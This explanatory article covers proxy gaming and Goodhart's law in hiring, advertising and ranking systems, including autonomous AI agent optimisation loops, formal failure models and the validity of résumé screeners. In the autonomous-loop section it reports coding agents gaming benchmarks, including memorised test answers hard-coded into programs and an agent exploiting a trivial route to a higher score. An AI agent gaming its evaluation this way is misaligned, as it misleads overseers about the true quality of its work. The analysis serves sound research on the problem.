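# Proxy gaming by AI agents in hiring, advertising and ranking systems

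## What do hiring, advertising and ranking systems measure in place of what they want?

Proxy gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score stands for. It has long been a problem in schools, hospitals and central banks. It also affects the software that screens job applicants, places adverts and orders search results or recommendations, because that software works by raising a number that is rarely what its owner cares about. In 2026 companies and researchers began using AI agents, which are programs built on large language models, to raise these numbers. An agent proposes a change to a system, tests it, keeps or discards it, and repeats the process, often hundreds of times, with nobody approving the steps.

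Suppose an employer wants to hire a good bookkeeper and four hundred people apply. The employer cannot watch them all keep books for a year before choosing one, so it buys software that ranks applicants by how closely the text of their résumés matches the text of the job posting. Good bookkeeping is the *intended outcome*, which is what the system's owner wants and is usually slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. The similarity score is the *proxy*, the quantity that the system measures and optimises instead.

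One applicant pastes phrases from the job posting into her résumé. Her score rises but her bookkeeping is no better, which makes this *proxy gaming*. Another applicant adds a payroll qualification that he had forgotten to list. His score rises too, but he deserves the higher rank because the employer has learnt something true about him. The employer can't distinguish the two edits by score alone, which is the main difficulty with proxy gaming.

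*Divergence* is the wider term, for any change in the proxy that the intended outcome does not match. It may be mild, as when scores climb a lot and new hires are only slightly better, or the outcome may get worse. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a vendor that retrains its software to agree more closely with recruiters' past shortlists can raise the score for years without finding any better bookkeepers. When an AI system raises a score used to train or grade it without a matching gain in the intended outcome, machine-learning researchers call this *reward hacking*. The size of the divergence also depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard someone tries to raise the proxy. Rewriting a résumé once is light pressure, while choosing the best-scoring of five hundred rewrites is heavy.

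Proxy gaming concerns only measurement proxies, which in hiring stand in for a result that the employer wants but cannot see. Discrimination law uses "proxy" to mean something that stands in for a trait the employer must not use. According to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026), California's regulations on automated employment decisions define a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". A postcode that reveals an applicant's likely race would be an example. One résumé score can contain both kinds of proxy, and an employer could remove every legal proxy and still have a score that is a poor measure of bookkeeping ability.

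### Proxies and goals in the three domains

| Domain | Proxy | Intended outcome | Where they can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Similarity of résumé and posting | Good work in the job | A résumé describes work in the applicant's own words |
| Hiring | Agreement with past hiring decisions | Good work in the job | Recruiters disagree with one another and repeat old mistakes |
| Advertising | Clicks | Lasting value to buyer and seller | Curiosity and slips of the thumb also produce clicks |
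| Advertising | Conversions (purchases, sign-ups) | Lasting value to buyer and seller | Some buyers would have bought anyway; some send the goods back |
| Ranking | Watch time | User satisfaction | People also watch things they later regret watching |
| Ranking | Offline ranking metrics | User satisfaction | Stored data covers only what an older system displayed |
| Ranking | Relevance ratings | User satisfaction | The rater is not the person who searched |

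These proxies are reasonable choices because they are easy to collect, plentiful and have some connection with the goal. They are available sooner than the outcomes that matter, but they are weaker evidence. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, describes clicks as frequent but weak evidence, and offers and hires as sparse and late. A recruitment platform can collect a million clicks before it finds out whether one hire worked out, and it may never find out.

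The frequent signals are weak because each can have several causes. A job seeker who does not apply for a job may never have seen it, may not want it, may expect a rejection, or may be unsuited to it, and the platform's log looks the same in all four cases. Zhao and Wei point out that clicks have a further weakness in a two-sided market, where sending too many applicants to one job burdens the employer and lowers each applicant's chances even as the click rate rises. They also warn against treating recruiters' agreement as the truth, since recruiters' judgements may reflect past inequities.

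One of the two main ways companies check changes to such systems is with an *offline metric*, a score computed on stored data, in minutes or hours, with no user involved. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Amazon's book recommendations, Recall@6. The team takes a book that a customer bought, finds the six books the model places nearest to it, and checks whether the customer's next purchase is among them. A model that engineers spent four weeks tuning by hand scored 3.79%. The metric is quick and repeatable, but it rewards a model for reproducing what customers did buy, and they were unlikely to buy a book that no earlier system had shown them. The team picked its metrics because they had an established correlation with results on live customers. That correlation is good evidence about past models, but weaker evidence about a new model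 chosen for its high score.

The other check is an *online test*, or A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns live users to the old or new version and compares what the two groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference beyond chance comes from the change. Online tests take longer, expose real users to versions that may be worse, and still record behaviour only over a short period. One talent-search system that Zhao and Wei review raised its click-through conversion rate by 17.29% in such a test. They consider such gains strong evidence that a system is useful to the marketplace, but not validation of hiring quality.

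Many teams therefore add a *guardrail metric*, a measure that must not get worse when a change improves the main one. A shop that tunes its adverts for sales might reject any version that also increases returns. Chandran and colleagues had to add such safeguards partway through their work, after an agent found a trivial way to raise its main score. But a guardrail is also a proxy, and it covers only the harms that somebody anticipated.

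### Who does the optimising

The owner of a ranking system and the people it ranks both try to get better results from it. Employers and their vendors adjust the ranking model, while applicants rewrite their résumés. A video site tunes its feed, and video makers choose titles to suit it. An employer hiring a bookkeeper wants good bookkeeping, so a misleading score will sooner or later harm the employer, but an applicant wants the job and has no particular reason to keep the score accurate.

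An AI agent can now do the work for either the employer or the applicant. An employer's agent may redesign the model that ranks résumés while an applicant's agent is rewriting a résumé to suit the old model. An agent's principal mostly gives it a score to improve. The employer also has a stake in the result and a good deal of unwritten knowledge about what a bookkeeper is for, but the agent has these only to the extent that someone wrote them into its instructions.

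### Goodhart's law

The standard name for what happens next, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, is a first-person account that reads as the economist Charles Goodhart's own. It reports that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

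Goodhart, later chief adviser at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published its papers in 1976, traces the first mention of Goodhart's law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. According to the reposted account, the remark was a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

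Goodhart's law concerns real correlations that break down when people try to use them to control outcomes. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Résumé matching relies on the same kind of correlation. Among people who wrote their résumés without considering software, those whose experience resembled the posting may well have made better bookkeepers.

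The version that most people quote came later. Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, states it as: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and was thinking of examinations. The more everyone expects a good degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another.

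Strathern's sentence is more memorable than Goodhart's but also more sweeping, since Goodhart wrote "tend to". Neither of them said how much pressure a measure can bear or how quickly it fails. Economists mostly read the law as a statement about people who change their behaviour once a target affects them. That reading fits applicants well. It fits less well when an agent tunes a model against a file of last year's purchases, because nobody in the file can react. The score and the goal can still diverge in that case, through mechanisms that need no human response.

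### The autonomous loop

The pattern that most such agents now follow became popular in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small project for improving the training of a language model. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, sets it out, the project has three files that matter. A human writes the instructions in one. Another prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. The agent may rewrite the remaining file, which contains the model and its training procedure, in any way it likes. The loop then runs as follows:

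1. The agent reads the instructions and the current state of the code, and picks an idea to try.
2. It edits its one file.
3. It trains the small language model for exactly five minutes, so that all trials have the same budget.
4. The fixed code returns a single number, validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Lower is better.
5. If the number has improved, the agent saves the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version. After a crash it attempts a few repairs and then gives up on the idea.
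6. It goes back to the first step. The instructions, as the notes *karpathy/autoresearch* summarise them, tell it never to stop and ask a human.

At five minutes per trial, the agent can run about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred in a night. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* reported that in one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the number from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A two-day run made about 700 attempts and found 20 improvements. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Karpathy then applied those 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This check outside the loop is the best reason to think that the gains were real.

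Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated tuning that large laboratories had used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. His larger claim was that a group of such agents could optimize "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Match scores, predicted click rates and Recall@6 are efficient to evaluate, but job performance and customer satisfaction are not, so a loop that needs an answer every few minutes, or even every few hours, will in practice run on proxies.

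Taking the person out of each step also removes an unwritten check. An engineer reviewing a change may reject it despite a better number because the change is silly, but the loop only compares two numbers. One user, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, let an agent run 40 experiments overnight; it kept nine, discarded 28 and crashed on three. Meanwhile, a code-tidying program on the same machine was changing one of the agent's settings from 0.5 to 0.3 each time it saved the file. The agent kept proposing ideas and logging plausible results for about four hours, until the user noticed that progress had stopped and read the logs. This was a fault rather than gaming, and anyone checking the running settings might have caught it.

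Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found actual gaming. They ran the loop three times each with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a real task, recognising which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript and dividing the transcript by verse. Codex's average error score was 0.0071, about a tenth of Claude's 0.0783. But each of the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, largely memorised answers to particular test items, while the Claude programs contained none. When the researchers tightened the set-up in four ways at once, including adding a hidden test set, both the memorising and the tenfold gap disappeared. Codex's underlying method was still somewhat better than Claude's at finding and dividing verses on the hidden items, so its inflated score had partly reflected real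 progress. Three runs per agent are thin evidence about the two products, but they show clearly that a rising score can combine real and spurious gains.

Karpathy and Amazon's team both locked away the scoring code, which stops an agent from cheating in the crudest way, by editing its own score. But the score may still be the wrong one to optimize. Chandran and colleagues write that the Amazon agent "never questions whether it is the right metric".

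Anyone who runs such a loop on a hiring filter, an advert or a feed therefore needs to know whether the owner can predict, before the run, that the score will diverge from the goal, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it. Noticing was easier in the verse experiment, because every transcript had a correct answer and a hidden test could expose the memorising at once. An employer with four hundred applicants for a bookkeeping job has no correct answers to check against, and will learn only about the person hired, after about a year.

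## Why does pushing a proxy harder move it away from the goal?

The employer with four hundred applicants has a score for each but cannot yet see how well any of them keeps books. Hiring the top scorer is usually better than choosing at random. Whether it stays better as the pool grows, or as an AI agent generates thousands of candidates, depends on why the score and the goal differ.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the reasons into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and they model pressure as accepting only cases whose M is above a threshold. Pushing harder means raising the threshold. The four mechanisms often occur together but do very different amounts of damage. The regressional mechanism is always present and is the mildest.

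### Regressional: good applicants and lucky ones

In the regressional model, the proxy score M equals the goal G plus noise. A high score is partly merit and partly luck, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck.

Suppose that bookkeeping ability and the noise in the résumé score are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Half of the variation in scores then comes from ability, so the best estimate of an applicant's ability is half the score, or E[G given M] = M/2. An employer who always takes the top scorer can expect the following:

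| Applicants | Score of the top scorer | Ability of the top scorer | Ability of the best applicant, if the employer could see it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

The shortfall roughly doubles between ten applicants and a thousand, and the score overstates ability by a growing amount. But the ability of the person hired also keeps rising, so an employer with a thousand applicants still gets a better bookkeeper than one with ten. In every row, the employer gets about 71% of what perfect information would have delivered, which matches the 0.71 correlation between score and ability in this example.

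Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It does not by itself make things worse, even when the error and the goal are related, as long as the two follow a joint normal distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out that case. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the average goal among cases scoring above a high cutoff *m* is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the half in the example above. The fraction is positive whenever the score and the goal are positively correlated to begin with, so under this distribution a proxy that starts out useful never becomes harmful.

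Among the people selected, however, the correlation between score and actual quality shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart. An employer who compares the top twenty scorers may find that their scores barely predict which of them is best, and wrongly conclude that the score was useless for finding the twenty.

### Extremal: scores outside the familiar range

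The calculation assumed that the score and the goal are related in the same way at every level of the score. In practice, somebody learned that relationship from ordinary cases, such as résumés that people wrote unaided. But hardly anyone matches a posting almost perfectly by describing a real career, so a résumé with a near-perfect match was most likely written from the posting.

Manheim and Garrabrant model such a change of regime by setting the goal *G* to *M* + *x* for scores *M* up to *a*, and to *M* + *y* above *a*. If *x* = 0, *y* = −4 and *a* = 3, a score of 2.9 goes with a goal value of 2.9, but a score of 3.1 goes with a goal value of −0.9. No amount of data from below 3 would reveal the drop. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

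Extremal failure can also happen without a change of regime, when the fitted relationship is too simple. A ranking team might find that satisfaction rises almost linearly with watch time in sessions of up to an hour. If the true relationship is curved, the curve may be too slight to notice in that range but may dominate at six hours, and a system that maximises watch time will push sessions towards that length.

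In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe the same problem in terms of behaviour. A proxy can correlate with the goal under existing behaviour, but optimising it can break the correlation and produce worse results than that behaviour did. An offline metric such as Amazon's Recall@6 could fail this way when an agent invents new kinds of model.

### Causal: raising the score without raising its cause

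Selection picks among cases that already exist, whereas an intervention changes them. In the bookkeeping example, an employer who chooses an applicant scoring two points higher gains one point of ability on average. If an applicant adds two points by rewording a résumé, the employer gains no ability. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *metric manipulation* for setting M directly while leaving G unchanged.

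They describe two subtler versions. In one, someone intervenes on a step between the goal and the metric. Satisfied viewers tend to let the next video play, which increases watch time. If the site turns on autoplay for everybody, watch time rises and stops depending on whether anyone is satisfied. In the other, the goal and the metric share a cause. Two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills every pupil in test-taking, that difference between them disappears, and one test predicts the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, but further drilling will achieve less and less.

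Pushing a proxy harder can move it away from the goal even when no one has made a mistake about the facts. A wind farm builder may have a perfect model of the wind in a valley, but building enough turbines slows the wind and makes the model wrong.

### Adversarial: other people's aims

The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with a different goal. Suppose a video site wants satisfied viewers, G_R, and ranks by watch time, M_R = G_R + X, where X is everything else that lengthens viewing, such as padding before the answer. A video maker wants to sell a food supplement, G_A, and chooses what to publish by M_A = G_A × X, which puts the strongest sales pitches into the most padded videos. If X averages zero over all possible videos, M_A is no guide to sales. Among the videos the site promotes, however, X is mostly positive, so the site's own ranking makes M_A a good guide. This is Manheim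 and Garrabrant's formal version of Campbell's law, a counterpart of Goodhart's law from social science.

A *cobra effect* arises when the owner of the metric creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus M_R. Job applicants have this kind of incentive once a screening score decides who gets an interview, and they will look for things that affect the score but that the employer had assumed were fixed. An AI agent whose instructions contain only a score is the limiting case, in which the old goal is zero and the new goal is just M_R.

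### When the highest scores are mostly error

The bell curve in the bookkeeping example hid an assumption that very large errors practically never happen. Many real quantities are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a well-known case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what such errors do to the goal when M = G + X, X is the error, and the cutoff on M rises without limit. They proved that the average goal among the accepted cases falls back to the average among all cases, given four assumptions:

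- The goal and the error are independent.
- The goal has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed. If two such errors add up to something enormous, one of them almost certainly did it alone.
- Extreme values of the goal are much rarer than extreme errors. Precisely, for some *p* greater than 1, the chance that the goal exceeds *t*, multiplied by *t* to the power *p*, becomes negligible beside the chance that the error exceeds *t*.

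For example, suppose that ability follows the standard normal curve, as before, but the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³ for *x* above 1. An applicant can score above 10 through an error of about that size, which one applicant in a thousand has, or through an ability of 9, which nobody on Earth has. So almost everyone who scores above 10 has ordinary ability and a very large error. Average ability is about 1.1 among applicants who score above 4, about 0.3 among those above 10, and about 0.03 among those above 100. An employer who raises the cutoff from 4 to 100 therefore loses nearly all the improvement in average ability that came from selecting by score.

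"Catastrophic" here therefore means only that the new hires are no better than people drawn at random from the pool. They are also no worse, because the error is independent of ability, so selecting on it gives a fair sample of the pool.

Even a light-tailed error can stop selection from improving the goal if the error is not independent of it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score equals ability for everyone whose ability lies outside the range −1 to 1. For everyone inside that range, the score is ability plus a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then needs either an error of at least four and a half standard deviations or an ability ten standard deviations above the mean, and the error is far more likely. As a result, nearly all the highest scorers have an ability between −1 and 1, however far the cutoff rises. If the light-tailed error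 were independent of ability, the ability of those selected would rise without limit as the cutoff rose.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that much depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. The table lists their main cases alongside the others. A *power law*, such as 1/*x*³, is a common kind of heavy tail.

| Goal | Error | The goal as selection tightens | Worked out by |
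|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the pool's average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising, and the score remains an excellent guide | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
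| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is smallest | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Tail thickest where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Only the last two rows end below the average of the pool, and in both the error depends on the goal. A news feed would fit the last row if its worst articles had the most erratic click rates, so that the few articles with enormous click counts were mostly among the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen even when the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every level of the goal, so an owner who checked only averages and variances would not notice the problem. A thinner tail is not always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential case, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because of how the error and the goal are linked.

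For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on selectivity. If the score and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no fewer than the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. I would not rely on these figures, because the rule comes from particular distributions with small errors. In another of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at about one in four million.

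El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends items to a user for 100 rounds and adjusts to the user's feedback, while the user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the program with a measure that got the user's real preference right but underestimated the drift. Across all versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy model whose parameters they chose. It does show that choosing the version with the highest measure can give a poor result even when the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8.

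There is little evidence on whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores of 16,000 generated answers looked close to normal, some scores of random text were ambiguous, and a deliberate search for extreme scores found only modest ones. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value were not independent. Click counts and watch time may well behave differently from reward models, because popular items tend to become more popular, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such feedback loops produce heavy tails.

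An AI system can still game a proxy when it is kept close to a trusted system. Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually penalise it for drifting from the original, using a measure called KL divergence that compares how often the two produce each output. Suppose the new chatbot behaves as before 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average reward rises by about a thousand. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not all that rare, the original chatbot already gave such answers often enough that the penalty for giving them more often is tiny. A rule that a new ranking model must agree with the old one on nearly every query would have the same weakness.

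### What the score leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any noise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people value several attributes, limited resources make it impossible to have more of all of them, and the proxy includes only some. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

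Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at or below 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

The feed starts with revenue and quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 16. The system has slack at first, so it can raise revenue and quality to about 3.7 without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. Trading some diversity and well-being for more revenue and quality still helps until all four reach 5, where the total is 20, the best possible, and the proxy is 10. Pushing the proxy to 14.1 puts revenue and quality at 7.07 each and the other two at zero,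 which lowers the total value to 14.1, less than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, but total value rises with it only until the proxy reaches 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimising a proxy can cause unlimited loss. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Optimising a fixed proxy then eventually drives total value below any given level, whatever optimisation method the system uses and whichever attributes the designers picked. The usual cause is diminishing returns. The tenth unit of revenue is worth less than the first, while the diversity given up for it becomes more valuable as it runs out.

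### Must every proxy fail?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that pushing a proxy hard enough makes it fail under certain conditions, not in every case. Much of the argument consists of repairs to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

Neth finds their condition for unlimited loss too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it shows only that value would collapse *if* the omitted attributes could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. Suppose that people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, that neither can go below zero, and that limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimisation ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, a total of about 4.25. The same proxy and the same optimisation pressure therefore produce a clear loss for a society that began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small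 gain for one that began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they began. The society at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but the one at (2, 2) does not. A recommendation site satisfies it if a feed with no diversity and as much revenue as possible would be worse than the present feed. Many owners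 could judge that without measuring diversity precisely.

An incomplete proxy can also do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, value is *x* + 2*y*, resources limit *x* + *y* to 5, and the proxy is *y* alone. Each unit of resources adds more value in *y* than in *x*, so putting everything into *y* maximises both the proxy and the goal. Along with the normal and thin-tailed cases above, this example refutes the universal claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a long analysis which takes AI risk seriously, also denies that the four mechanisms make every proxy harmful.

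Part of the disagreement is about what "proxy failure" means. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues (2024) call it an inherent risk of goal-oriented systems, but they mean only that the proxy diverges from the goal. Neth uses the same term for cases where the goal gets worse. The regressional mechanism alone is enough to make the proxy diverge from the goal but, as the bookkeeping table shows, not enough to make the goal get worse.

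Researchers still disagree about very capable systems. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that for general-purpose AI the harmful kind of divergence is the plausible default. They reason that human preferences have many dimensions that no formal objective covers, that the error can grow along any of them, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The last premise is persuasive, but it supports caution better than it supports a prediction, because the error's tail could be thin even if nobody knows its thickness. The argument is also weaker for a résumé ranker, which can only reorder the people who applied.

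Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an agent able to reach almost any outcome will reach the one with the highest proxy score. Unless the designer has supplied information about that outcome, it is no better than an arbitrary one, and most arbitrary outcomes are terrible. An agent that acts at random, by contrast, mostly leaves the world as it was. They calculate that a safe objective would need an impractically large number of bits of information. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of similar outcomes. They acknowledge this limitation, and an extension that groups similar outcomes only partly relaxes the assumption.

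Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can convey, optimising some proxy with a limited amount of pressure does better than not optimising at all, provided that the options that looked equally good beforehand are not in fact all equally good. The proof establishes only that such a proxy and amount of pressure exist, so designers can't use it to work out when to stop optimising.

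Whether pushing a proxy harder can hurt the goal also depends on which policies the system can choose from. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the system may choose any policy, including every random mixture of actions, this holds only when the proxy or the true reward is constant, which makes the proxy useless. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. An agent that compares five hundred versions of a ranking model is choosing from a finite list, so a safe metric is possible, but this result does not show that click rate is one.

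### When a proxy is safe to push

Taken together, these results give a set of conditions. No single one is enough, since each blocks a different route to harm.

- The error is unrelated to the goal and has light tails, or at least a thinner tail than the goal.
- The pressure stays within the range where someone has checked the relationship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the requirement well: validation has to take place under the selection and interventions that the proxy will guide.
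- The available ways of raising the score work by raising the goal. Learning payroll software meets this condition and copying the job posting does not.
- Nobody with other aims can move the score cheaply.
- Whatever the proxy omits stays fixed, or matters so little that its loss is worth the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is a gain in total value if the system cannot change the attributes the proxy omits and the proxy values the others correctly given the current levels of the omitted ones. They also prove that a changing proxy can work where a fixed one fails. The designer builds the proxy from the attributes that matter most at the moment, lets the system improve them a little without wasting resources, and then chooses again. The system must move slowly enough for the designer to update the proxy in time.

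Neth objects that to know which attribute matters most right now, the designer would have to measure every attribute and the total value, and a proxy was needed because those measurements were missing. Neth's more modest alternative is to optimise until the total value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the total value is rising or falling. A video site might learn that from a survey within weeks, but an employer who hires one bookkeeper a year would wait a long time to see a trend.

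## How well does a screening score stand in for job performance?

An employer that hires one bookkeeper a year cannot judge a screening score from its own hires, so it has to trust the score. That trust needs evidence even if every applicant writes an honest résumé. The evidence needed is of what personnel psychologists call *validity*, which here means how closely scores correlate with later job performance. Studies of automated screeners rarely measure validity, and mostly measure something easier to measure.

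### What screeners learn from

A score for how closely a résumé matches a job posting contains no information about anyone's work. A model trained on recruiters' past decisions contains a little more, because recruiters know things about the job, but it also learns from decisions they made in a hurry. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites research in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

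Some vendors train their screening models on people who already hold the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, did this between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the current employees. If an employer supplied its 50 best bookkeepers, the score might reflect ability, but it could equally reflect what sets bookkeepers apart from other people, because the model was not trained to tell good bookkeepers from bad ones. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance.

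Newer screeners often ask a general-purpose language model for a rating. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 172,800 pairings of synthetic freelancer profiles and projects, and asked for the probability of hiring on a 10-point scale. The ratings were close to a weighted sum of the attributes in the profile, with the heaviest penalties for too little experience and no history on the freelance platform. Both are sensible criteria, but nobody had set the weights, and because the freelancers were invented, there was no work to compare the ratings with. The wording of the request may matter too. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a model asked for a hiring probability might consider whether the freelancer would accept the project, which has nothing to do with how well they would do it.

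Training a screening model on job performance itself would bring its score closest to the employer's goal, but few employers have the data. At the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied, only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

### Selective labels

An employer sees how people perform only after hiring them, so its data cover only those whom the selection process favoured, and better record-keeping would not supply the rest. This is the *selective labels* problem. An employer will notice if the bookkeeper it hires turns out to be poor, but it will probably never find out if the screener ranked an excellent one 350th out of 400.

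Retraining the screener on new results corrects only some of its mistakes. Suppose it overrates economics graduates and underrates theatre graduates. The company interviews the economics graduates, some do badly, and the screener learns to score that group lower. The company doesn't interview the theatre graduates, so it gets no new data on them and their scores stay too low. Over time, mistaken rejections make up a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

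Li and colleagues asked whether a screener could do better by deliberately picking some applicants it was unsure about. They had 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and 90% of the interviews that followed still did not lead to a hire. Li and colleagues built two algorithms on the 2016–2017 data and let each choose interviewees from the later applicants:

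- The supervised algorithm estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picked the highest.
- The exploring algorithm added a bonus to the same kind of estimate. The bonus was 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was compared with the training data, so the score approximated the top of a 95% confidence interval. Of two applicants with equal prospects, the algorithm picked the one it knew less about.

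| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% | 38% |

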